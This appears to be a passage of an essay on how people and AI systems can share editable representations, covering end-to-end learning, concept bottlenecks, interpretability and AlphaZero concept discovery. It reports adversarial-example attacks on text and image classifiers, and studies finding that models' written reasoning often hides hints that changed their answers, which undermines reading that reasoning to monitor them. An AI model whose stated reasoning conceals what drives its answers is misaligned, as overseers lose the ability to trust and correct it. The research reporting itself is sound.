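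In LexiTags, the purpose comes mostly from the word the user types. The tag "wedding" gives the program the reason the tailor's page matters, and choosing one of WordNet's senses of the word adds very little. If LexiTags were built today, a model could fill in the senses and the user could correct them. The best models are about 95 per cent accurate, so a user with 400 tags would have about 20 senses to correct instead of 400 to choose, though they would have to notice the mistakes.

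A model with the user's history could often infer the purpose too. In 2013 Veres was already exploring how to use people's earlier tags to rank the senses of new ones. A sociologist who has saved 30 pages about Actor Network Theory probably means that theory the next time they type ANT. A model with access to the user's calendar might also connect the tailor with a wedding in June.

History is less reliable when the purpose is new, or when the calendar contains both a wedding and an interview. The person may also not have a purpose yet. They might save the tailor's page out of vague interest and decide what it is for only when the program asks, much as the strategists using IBM's prototype discovered their preferences by making choices.

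Guessing can also cause problems. One of Haslhofer's participants was "freaked out" when the program suggested the tag "Non-resident Indian", which described his status. A program that draws on someone's email or calendar could easily cause more discomfort like this. Wrong guesses can also lead to further errors, because LexiTags uses stored tags to work out categories and could use them to rank senses later.

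For this part of the task, more information about the user may therefore help more than a more capable model. A designer could measure how much this information helps by hiding some of a user's tags and having a model predict them, first from the page alone and then from the page and the user's history. If history makes a kind of tag predictable, the program can fill it in and let the user correct it. It should keep asking the user about the rest, especially when a wrong tag would make the page hard to find.

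## How end-to-end learning differs

LexiTags can ask its user a useful question because its designers chose where the program stops and what it has at that point, which is a word and a list of possible senses. Veres acknowledged that few modern AI systems work this way. He wrote that neural networks typically learn "end-to-end" from large collections of examples, with the focus on getting from input to output. He thought this made strong symbiosis difficult to achieve.

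### Training from the output backwards

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based training of a system as a whole, however many parts it has. A network with three layers, for example, is a chain of three functions:

h₁ = f₁(x; w₁)

h₂ = f₂(h₁; w₂)

y = f₃(h₂; w₃)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and h₁ and h₂ are the lists of numbers that pass between the layers. Each w stands for one layer's weights. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how far y is from the right answer, and the gradient is how much L would change if a weight changed slightly. For the first layer, the chain rule of calculus gives a product that runs from the loss back through every later layer:

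∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂h₂ × ∂h₂/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂w₁

Training uses these gradients to adjust all three layers at once.

The intermediate numbers affect the loss only through y. Suppose one layer of a document tagger produces two numbers, a for how much a page is about clothes and b for how much it is about money, and the next layer uses 2a + b. A person could read a and b and correct them. But another network could produce p = a + b and q = a − b, and its next layer could use 1.5p + 0.5q, which also equals 2a + b. Both networks have the same outputs and the same loss, so training does not favour the one a person can read. Real networks apply a non-linear function between layers, which rules out some such substitutions, but their loss still contains no term for readability.

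Training may produce readable numbers anyway. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found units in a digit-recognising network that responded most to a particular kind of pen stroke. But random mixtures of units responded to strokes just as clearly, so single units were no better than mixtures for finding the network's concepts. Intermediate layers can also be less useful by themselves. In a speaker-recognition test in *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019), the middle layers of a network trained end to end on labels performed worse than layers trained one at a time.

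Designers can give a network separate parts for vision, memory and planning, but as Glasmachers points out, "nothing enforces" that each part learns its intended role. He also expected this to make large systems hard to train. In one experiment, he stacked small modules that only had to pass on one of ten symbols unchanged. Each extra module made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight of ten attempts had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. He built these modules to expose the problem, and it has not prevented much deeper networks from learning, such as Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 36 layers. The remaining difficulty for symbiosis is that people don't know what the parts do.

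### Two ways to tag a page

A designed program like LexiTags might pick out "suit" on a tailor's website, ask the user which sense is meant, and work out a category from the answer. If the program files the page under "litigation", the user can see that the sense was wrong, change it, and let the program redo the last step.

An end-to-end tagger learns from, say, a million pages and the tags people gave them. Given the text of the tailor's page, it produces "menswear". If it produces "litigation" instead, the user can delete the tag or add a sentence to the input. A developer can add the page to the training data, which will shift weights throughout the network. But neither can find an intermediate step where they could supply the clothes sense and let the network continue.

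The network still has large advantages. In a designed program, each step works from the conclusions of earlier ones, so mistakes accumulate. If three automatic steps are each right 90 per cent of the time and no step can correct an earlier mistake, the program gets about 73 per cent of pages right. A step that picks the legal sense of "suit" also discards the evidence for the other sense, such as the captions about jackets. A network can keep the evidence for both senses until it produces its output.

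The network's designers also don't need a correct theory of the task. LexiTags needed DBpedia to fill gaps in WordNet, whereas a network can pick up new words from new pages. It can also improve with more data and a larger model, without anyone redesigning its steps. Glasmachers is mainly interested in the limits of end-to-end learning, but among the merits he lists are that every learning step is directed at the final goal and that the method fits machine learning's general aim of taking the human expert "out of the loop". Veres, by contrast, wanted to put the expert back in the loop.

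### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives the best-known argument for general methods over built-in human knowledge. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he saw that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a method that relied on search or learning with far more computing power overtook the program.

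In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use the special structure of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and cylinders, while modern networks learn almost all of what to look for. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run. He accepted that human knowledge and computing power need not conflict, but thought they usually do in practice, partly because working on one leaves less time for the other.

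This seriously challenges Veres, who wanted a theory of how word meanings combine and built both his programs on a hand-made dictionary. The history of word sense disambiguation since 2017 also fits Sutton's pattern well.

People still argue about how far the lesson extends. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computing power combined with general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems this approach can't solve, and suggests designing tools for those. Feng, August and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, propose that planning scientific research may be such a problem. Experts seldom write down the tacit knowledge they use, so models have little of it to learn from, and there may be no single correct plan for training to reward. The paper dates from when GPT-4o was a leading model, and developers could narrow the gap by recording how experts work.

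In all of Sutton's examples, the machine works alone and somebody can score the result. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript has a correct version. End-to-end training needs a target like these. If the right tag depends on why a particular person saved a page, the target has to come from that person or from something that predicts what they would say.

Sutton also criticises building human thinking into the machine, whereas a cognitive hypothesis is about the person who uses it. A doctor may reason better with "8 out of 103" than with "7.8 per cent", whether the figures come from Bayes' theorem or a neural network. A designer can therefore accept the bitter lesson about how a machine should reach its results and still need psychology to decide how to present them. The bitter lesson and the psychology conflict when the designer forces the machine to work through a format chosen for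 people, because that format may leave out information the machine could have used.

### Does changing the middle do harm?

Veres went further and claimed that in the rare cases where someone intervenes in an end-to-end system at an algorithmic level, the result gets worse. His evidence was two papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

In one paper, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. In their examples from AlexNet, an image classifier, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled every one an ostrich. Networks with different designs or training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

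The other paper, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017), extended the attack to text. It used a network's gradients to find the words that most affected the network's decisions. The classifier assigned a 99.7 per cent probability that a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange was about a company. Inserting the word "historic" made it assign an 88.6 per cent probability that the description was about a building. Misspelling "film" as "flim" made it label a description of a film as being about a company.

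The researchers changed only the input, and they chose each change because it would cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues showed how much that choice matters by comparing such changes with random noise on images of digits. The network still got 51 per cent right when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it got none right after far smaller changes designed to fool it.

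*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers, which have no intermediate layers to interfere with, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the vulnerability is not specific to networks with many layers either.

Szegedy and colleagues even improved a network by changing its intermediate steps. While training a small network to recognise digits, they repeatedly altered each layer's outputs in ways designed to cause errors, and trained the layers above on the altered versions. Its error rate fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a similar network without this treatment and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, a standard technique. They saw an improvement only when they altered the layers' outputs in this way. The result was preliminary and involved no human judgement, but it contradicts the claim that Veres cited the paper to support.

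A better test is to replace one internal step with a known alternative and check whether the output changes as predicted. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to follow, using made-up names so that the model could not have learned the answers in training. The model wrote down each step. The researchers then replaced the model's internal numbers at one step with numbers from a run in which that step had come out differently. In 76.9 per cent of cases, the final answer changed to the one they had predicted, compared with 11.3 per cent when they inserted the same numbers at a random position.

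The experiment replaced an internal step with a different one that was no better, so it shows that people can control such a step but not that they can improve it. Still, if the effect of a change is this predictable, a person who knows the right step could in principle correct a wrong one.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that adversarial examples remain a problem for image classifiers. These examples are evidence that a network's categories depend on features that people do not notice. A person who looks at an altered photograph sees nothing wrong with it, so showing people the network's input may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes.

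### Where people enter a language model

Current language models involve people at several points.

| Where | What people contribute | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text itself, and decisions about which text to include | Before training |
| Labels | Example answers for the model to imitate | During training |
| Preference feedback | Judgements about which of two answers is better | During training |
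| Prompts | Instructions, examples and documents | Before each answer |
| Plans and written reasoning | Changes to unfinished work | While the model is working |

What people contribute before and during training changes the model's weights, and so affects its answers to everyone. Preference feedback usually concerns finished answers, so it also measures success at the output. A prompt is part of the input. Strong symbiosis requires a person to intervene between the question and the answer, and only someone who edits a plan or written reasoning does that.

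This is possible because a language model produces text a piece at a time and uses what it has already written as input for the next piece. Anyone can read this text, even though the model's internal numbers may be unreadable. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce a lot of it, and software can pause them and let a person edit that text.

### Planning with Cocoa

Feng and colleagues' system, Cocoa, lets a researcher and an AI agent work from a shared plan inside a document editor. The researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent suggests several plans, each a list of steps such as searching for papers, grouping them by topic and summarising what they have in common. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or to themselves.

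The researcher can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. If the agent finds a list of papers, the researcher can remove some and add others before the next step uses the list. Cocoa stops when it reaches a step the researcher has kept. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent suggests new ones.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chatbot that used the same agent, based on GPT-4o. Sixteen researchers, mostly PhD students, tried both on open questions from their own projects. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, a statistically significant difference. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent about 34 per cent of the session just reading output with Cocoa and 54 per cent with the chatbot. They spent more time changing the agent's work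 with Cocoa, editing 28 of the 86 steps and reassigning 15.

People used the plan to intervene, but the study does not show that they got better results. Feng and colleagues did not report an independent assessment of the research, and participants' feeling of control is a poor substitute for one. The chatbot also had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of working through it jointly.

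Most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and others because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, usually those involving strategic decisions, close reading or the main idea of a project. One participant kept the final step because they did not trust the agent with work nobody had done before. These seven had volunteered to continue, so a larger trial might get different results.

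Cocoa's plan is a shared representation because both the researcher and the agent can read it, change it and act on it. But the agent doesn't depend on the researcher, since it can run the entire plan alone.

Editing a model's reasoning is harder. Pang, Li and colleagues (*Interactive Reasoning*, 2025) built Hippo, which turns the DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning into a tree of topics and pauses to ask users about their circumstances. Sixteen people used it to think through dilemmas, such as whether to take over their parents' finances. They rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for ordinary editable text, but were not significantly more satisfied with the answers.

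Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo asked them to. One said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." A designer therefore has to work out where a person has something to add, not just make every step editable. But too many questions can put people off. Another participant felt that a model that kept asking for confirmation could not be very good.

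A different approach is to change how the model writes its reasoning. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), models wrote self-contained steps that users could check and correct individually. Participants found this format more useful and easier to use than standard written reasoning.

### Is ordinary language a shared representation?

People and language models can both read and change English text, but the text is a shared representation only if the model also computes with it. If the model reaches its answer in some other way and the written steps are only a plausible explanation, correcting them may not change the answer.

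Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. The written steps are then much like h₁ and h₂, because they affect the reward only through the answer. They usually look meaningful because the model first learned to write from human text, but this reward doesn't require them to be accurate.

One way to check them is to add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models this way on multiple-choice questions, with hints such as a suggestion that the user already favoured one answer. The share of changed answers where the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are uncertain, because different ways of classifying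 the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a simpler count of key words, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside models and likewise found that concepts affecting an answer do not always appear in the written reasoning.

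A text can leave something out and still affect the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely agrees with the answer from reasoning the answer depends on. To detect dependence, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this too. When they edited a written step instead of the internal numbers behind it, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time. They warn that this overstates how far the model had relied on the step, since changing the numbers worked less often. For symbiosis, 88.2 per cent is still the more relevant figure, because a user would edit the text. The model had little choice in their task, since it could reach the answer only through the invented facts.

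Editing a model's reasoning often affects its answer less on more familiar problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put a mistake into one step of a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between tasks, but this does not explain the pattern, because wrong numbers led to wrong answers 64.5 per cent of the time in a harder type of arithmetic problem.

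Jia and Mu see this as a problem for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, because on easy tasks the text may have little to do with the answer. The result is less discouraging for a user who wants to correct a model, because every inserted step was wrong and the user would want the model to recover. The 40.9 per cent figure is worrying for that user, since a mistake made while editing a hard problem may well carry through to the answer.

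Users need models that accept good corrections, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Interaction* that models often do not. For example, after a user corrects the second of four steps, the model might repeat its original, wrong third and fourth steps. The researchers therefore built software that processes the edited reasoning before returning it to the model. The software highlights the edit, trims the text before it, removes most of what follows and hides numbers that might prompt the old answer. Another model can then rewrite the result. Corrections made this way succeeded over 25 per cent more often than explaining the mistake in conversation, and used about 40 per cent fewer tokens.

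Written language is therefore a shared representation for some tasks and models but not for others. A designer can test whether it is one by editing the written steps and checking whether the answers change. Software can make the model depend more on the text by running each step separately and supplying only the edited result of the previous step. The model then can't reach the answer the way it originally did, but it also can't use the original question to detect a mistake in the person's edit.

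Even this option depends on models continuing to reason in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes research, mostly aimed at improving accuracy and efficiency, on models that do some or all of their reasoning in internal numbers. Such a model might produce no written steps for a person to edit.

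## Giving a learned network concepts that people can read and change

To correct a model that computes its answers using internal numbers, a person has to know what those numbers mean and which ones to change. A designer can make the network use concepts that people have named in advance, or connect it to a program that already works with readable symbols. Researchers can also train a network in the usual way and look for concepts inside it afterwards.

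### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagined a radiologist who tells a network that a knee X-ray shows a bone spur and wants to see whether its arthritis grade changes. An ordinary network has nowhere to enter that information. Theirs has two parts. The first, g, takes the input x and predicts a score for each concept on a list. The second, f, computes the answer y from those scores and nothing else:

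c = g(x)

y = f(c)

To build one, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and trains it on examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. The developer can train both parts together with this loss:

L = L(answer) + λ × L(concepts)

Ordinary end-to-end training uses only the first term. The second term penalises wrong concept scores, with weight λ. The developer can also train the parts separately, so that f learns from the true concept values, or train g first and then train f on g's predictions.

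Suppose a network of this kind reads Veres's sentence about someone who will go to the river bank and, if the line isn't too long, have a picnic by the water. The figures in this example are invented.

| Concept | Network's score | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Water is nearby | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outdoor leisure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People queue for service | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The second part of the network combines the scores and turns the total into a probability that "bank" has its financial meaning:

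s = 3 × queue − water − leisure

P(financial) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

At first, s is 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −1.4, which gives the financial meaning a probability of 20 per cent, so the network outputs the river meaning. The user notices that the score for a queue is low, perhaps because the network interpreted "line" as a fishing line. Changing that score to 1 raises s to 1.3 and the probability to 79 per cent, so the network now outputs the financial meaning.

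Here the user could just as easily have picked the meaning of "bank" directly. The method is more useful when people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, many people can see that a bird has red wings without knowing its species.

### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues tried the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the network predicted ten clinical features, such as how much the joint space had narrowed, and then graded the arthritis from 0 to 3. For the birds, it predicted 112 attributes and then chose one of 200 species. The X-ray column below gives the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted grade and the right one.

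| Network | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, g trained first | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. One of the bottleneck networks, trained on about a quarter of the X-ray data, did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

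Replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, though it took corrections to several groups of attributes. The researchers chose these groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

A program made the corrections by entering the true values from the dataset, with no radiologist or birdwatcher involved. Most of the X-ray values used for corrections came from a single radiologist, which led Koh and colleagues to suggest that one radiologist and the network together might do better than either alone, though they said showing this would require more careful studies with people. The bird results are even more optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and all birds of a species had the same recorded attributes.

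The concept layer also made the network rely less on irrelevant clues. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of place during training and then shuffling the places for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species of 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck networks. Each attribute belongs to several species, so it had appeared against several types of background during training.

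### When a score means more than its name

Correcting the concept scores made the results slightly worse in one of the X-ray networks that Koh and colleagues trained. They had given errors in those scores very little weight during training (λ = 0.01), so the scores no longer matched the concepts closely.

A score can then carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. In the "bank" example, the trained network might score the queue at 0.10 when the sentence mentions a boat and 0.14 when it doesn't, and its second part might use the difference. A user would take both scores to mean that there is probably no queue. Correcting either score to 1 gives the second part the right value for the queue but removes the information about the boat.

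*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) proposes a check that any developer could run by retraining the network with fewer concepts. A single clinical feature may be a poor predictor of arthritis severity, so accuracy should drop a lot when only one is kept. If it hardly drops, the remaining scores must encode information beyond the concepts they are named for. The result also depends heavily on λ, so a developer would need to repeat the check at the value they plan to use.

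Training the two parts separately prevents f from learning a private code, because f is trained only on true concept values. Koh and colleagues found that this version had the lowest X-ray error when all ten concepts were corrected, but did slightly worse than the others without corrections. A designer who expects people to intervene should therefore accept a network that is slightly less accurate on its own.

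A different problem arises if the list of concepts leaves out something important, because f can't use it. The developer can add a direct connection from the input to the answer, but information about the bone spur may then reach the answer that way too, so correcting the bone spur score may have little effect.

Labelling takes the most work, since every training example needs a value for every concept. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra work may be small when a doctor has to look at the X-ray anyway. For text, a language model could supply most of the labels, though its mistakes would then become part of what the concept scores mean. Choosing the concepts is harder than labelling them. Radiologists already grade arthritis by agreed features, but a general-purpose language model answers questions on almost any subject, and no list of 112 concepts would cover them all.

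A concept bottleneck meets the requirement for a shared representation very well, because the person can see the network's scores and change some of them, and the network continues from the changed scores. But the network doesn't depend on the person, because it fills in every score itself. A designer could make it depend on the person by including a concept that the input doesn't contain. For example, when someone saves a tailor's website, the score for "this is for a wedding" could be left for only the user to set.

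### Grouping pictures with the help of words

Veres thought strong symbiosis was highly compatible with neural-symbolic systems, which combine networks that learn from examples with programs that apply explicit rules to explicit statements. One way to combine them is to extract logical rules from a trained network. Veres was more interested in heterogeneous transfer learning, which uses one kind of data to help a computer learn about another. His example was a 2009 method by Qiang Yang and colleagues that uses text to help sort images.

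The task is to group unlabelled photographs by what they show. The computer first describes each photograph by small local features that stay much the same when an object is larger, smaller or turned. It then counts how often each feature occurs in each unlabelled photograph. It also counts how often each feature occurs with each word in a separate collection of photographs that people have tagged.

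Suppose one unlabelled photograph shows a bicycle's wheel and another shows only its frame. The two have no features in common, so a program that compares them directly would put them in different groups. But in the tagged collection, spokes and frames both often occur with the word "bicycle". The program can use these features to link both photographs to the word and group them together.

Veres suggested that a person and a computer could adjust the features together until the results were best for that person. This might suit someone who wants holiday photographs grouped by trip rather than by subject. But the features are numerical descriptions of small patches of an image, and a user would not know which numbers to change. The user could more easily say that two photographs belong together and let the computer adjust the features, but then the features would no longer be something both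 can read.

In the original method, information flows only from people to the computer. The method takes little extra labour because other people had already tagged the pictures for their own reasons. The computer depends on those tags as a classifier depends on its labels, but it sorts the photographs without human help.

### A language model in the user's place

A newer system comes much closer to what Veres wanted, and it deals with word senses, the example he used. In *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Zhao and Forbus (2025) combined a rule-based parser with Phi-4, a Microsoft language model. The parser uses a knowledge base of more than 80,000 concepts to turn sentences into logical statements that a computer can reason with.

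For "The traffic light turned yellow", the parser finds 18 possible meanings of "turned". In one, the light becomes something else. In another, it only changes its state. A third is about submitting a document. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. It uses templates to turn each logical meaning into rough English, such as "turn is a becoming; traffic light is acted on during turned".
2. It gives Phi-4 the sentence and the numbered list of meanings, and asks for a number.
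3. It converts the number back into the logical meaning and discards any analysis of the sentence that conflicts with it.
4. It moves on to the next ambiguous word, with fewer meanings left to choose from.

The choice between the first two meanings affects later reasoning. If a program chose the meaning in which the light turned into something else, it could conclude that the traffic light no longer exists and look for whoever replaced it.

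Zhao and Forbus tested the system on 114 ambiguous words in 50 sentences. It chose the right broad category of meaning for 84.2 per cent of the words and the right specific meaning for 82.5 per cent. BERT, trained to choose the broad category, was right for 69.3 per cent. The comparison figure for specific meanings, 20.2 per cent, is much less informative because BERT chose only the category, and the researchers then picked a meaning within it at random.

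The test is small, and one of the researchers wrote the answer key alone. The researchers plan to use more annotators and sentences. The results can't be compared with scores on WordNet because the lists of meanings are different.

Some of the errors would be obvious to anyone. In a sentence about vandals who threw a rock at a window, Phi-4 chose the meaning of a window on a computer screen. When a gardener wanted his plants to flourish, it chose a meaning about gaining wealth. Because each choice limits the next, a mistake can rule out the right meaning of a later word.

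This is almost the same design as LexiTags. A program lists the possible meanings, something outside the program picks one, and the program continues from there. Zhao and Forbus use a language model to pick the meaning, where Veres relied on the user. The parser and the language model exchange information in a form that people can more or less read, and the system needed no labelled training examples. It still needed the knowledge base and the templates, though Zhao and Forbus say from experience that the templates take little work.

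The parser needs outside help to choose a meaning, but that help doesn't have to come from a person. A design can therefore have an exchange at the algorithmic level and a real dependence between its two sides even when both are machines, although Veres treated these features and human involvement together. A person could still take part, such as by checking the chosen meanings before the program reasons from them. The rough English would need improving first, since "turn is a turning" gives a person little help in choosing between 18 options.

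### Concepts from AlphaZero

All these designs start with concepts people already have. A network that outperforms people at a task may also use concepts nobody has thought of, which a list written in advance would leave out.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to the network's internal numbers, even though the program had never seen a human game.

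Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction, or vector, in the network's internal numbers. To find these vectors, they focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

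For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with worse ones from the same search. If z⁺ is the list of internal numbers at one step of the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse one, they looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. A vector like this measures something that the preferred plan has more of. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They also kept as many entries of v as possible at zero, to leave out irrelevant information.

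Most of the vectors were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represented. For each concept, they found positions that illustrated it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. Requiring that the earlier version not already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

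The second stage tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the patterns of internal numbers that AlphaZero's own games produce, and again from those that human games produce. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match every time, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

### Teaching the grandmasters

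Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

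| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall accuracy rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. It improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

For example, in one puzzle a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour helped because the pawn's move weakened the protection around Black's king. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn's move, the same sacrifice would lose.

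Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters by combining them, and one grandmaster described another of its plans as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied other surprising moves by AlphaZero would have helped rule this out. The study also measured only performance on puzzles, so it doesn't show whether anyone won more games.

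Information flowed only from the machine to the people. AlphaZero lost no accuracy, because nobody changed it, and its play did not depend on the grandmasters. Most of the work went into finding concepts worth teaching, followed by hours of concentration from some of the world's best players. If anything, this kind of teaching makes people less dependent on the machine, since they can use what they have learned without it.

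It could still help make a symbiosis possible by adding to the concepts that both sides use. But the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and never received names for them. A chess position is also a representation that people and programs already share. In a field without a shared representation, showing people examples of what a vector measures might teach them much less.

### What single neurons respond to

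A more direct approach is to read the network's units, or neurons, one at a time. Until recently this looked unpromising. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by mixing unrelated ones. They trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixtures, and studied that network instead.

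Nick Cammarata, who had helped publish some of the original examples, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes much of the confusion to design flaws in Inception v1 and to poor tools. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. According to a report in *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

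A neuron in a language model can have a positive or negative value, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate halves. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these signed halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Jobs that look unrelated often grew from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

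Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how much weight to give a neuron's weak responses and on what counts as one job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, provides firmer measurements on a related model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom contains what a given neuron responds to, but the descriptions also helped to predict how strongly neurons fired from word to word. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that mix unrelated jobs.

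In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons do instead of what activates them. Each neuron in the relevant layers has a fixed vector w. When the neuron has the value a, it adds a × w to a running list of numbers that later layers use. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

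One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes "John" more likely in response to both a question about password-cracking software, where it refers to the program John the Ripper, and one about the author of a Gospel, where it refers to the evangelist. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at the questions that activate it.

By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on combinations of neurons. Cammarata's essay accepts that early networks could be messy, so the result doesn't directly contradict it. But the result does suggest that how well single neurons explain a network varies between networks.

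Critics also doubt how much the new findings explain. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a person can know what most of the parts respond to but very little about how they work together.

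### From reading neurons to changing them

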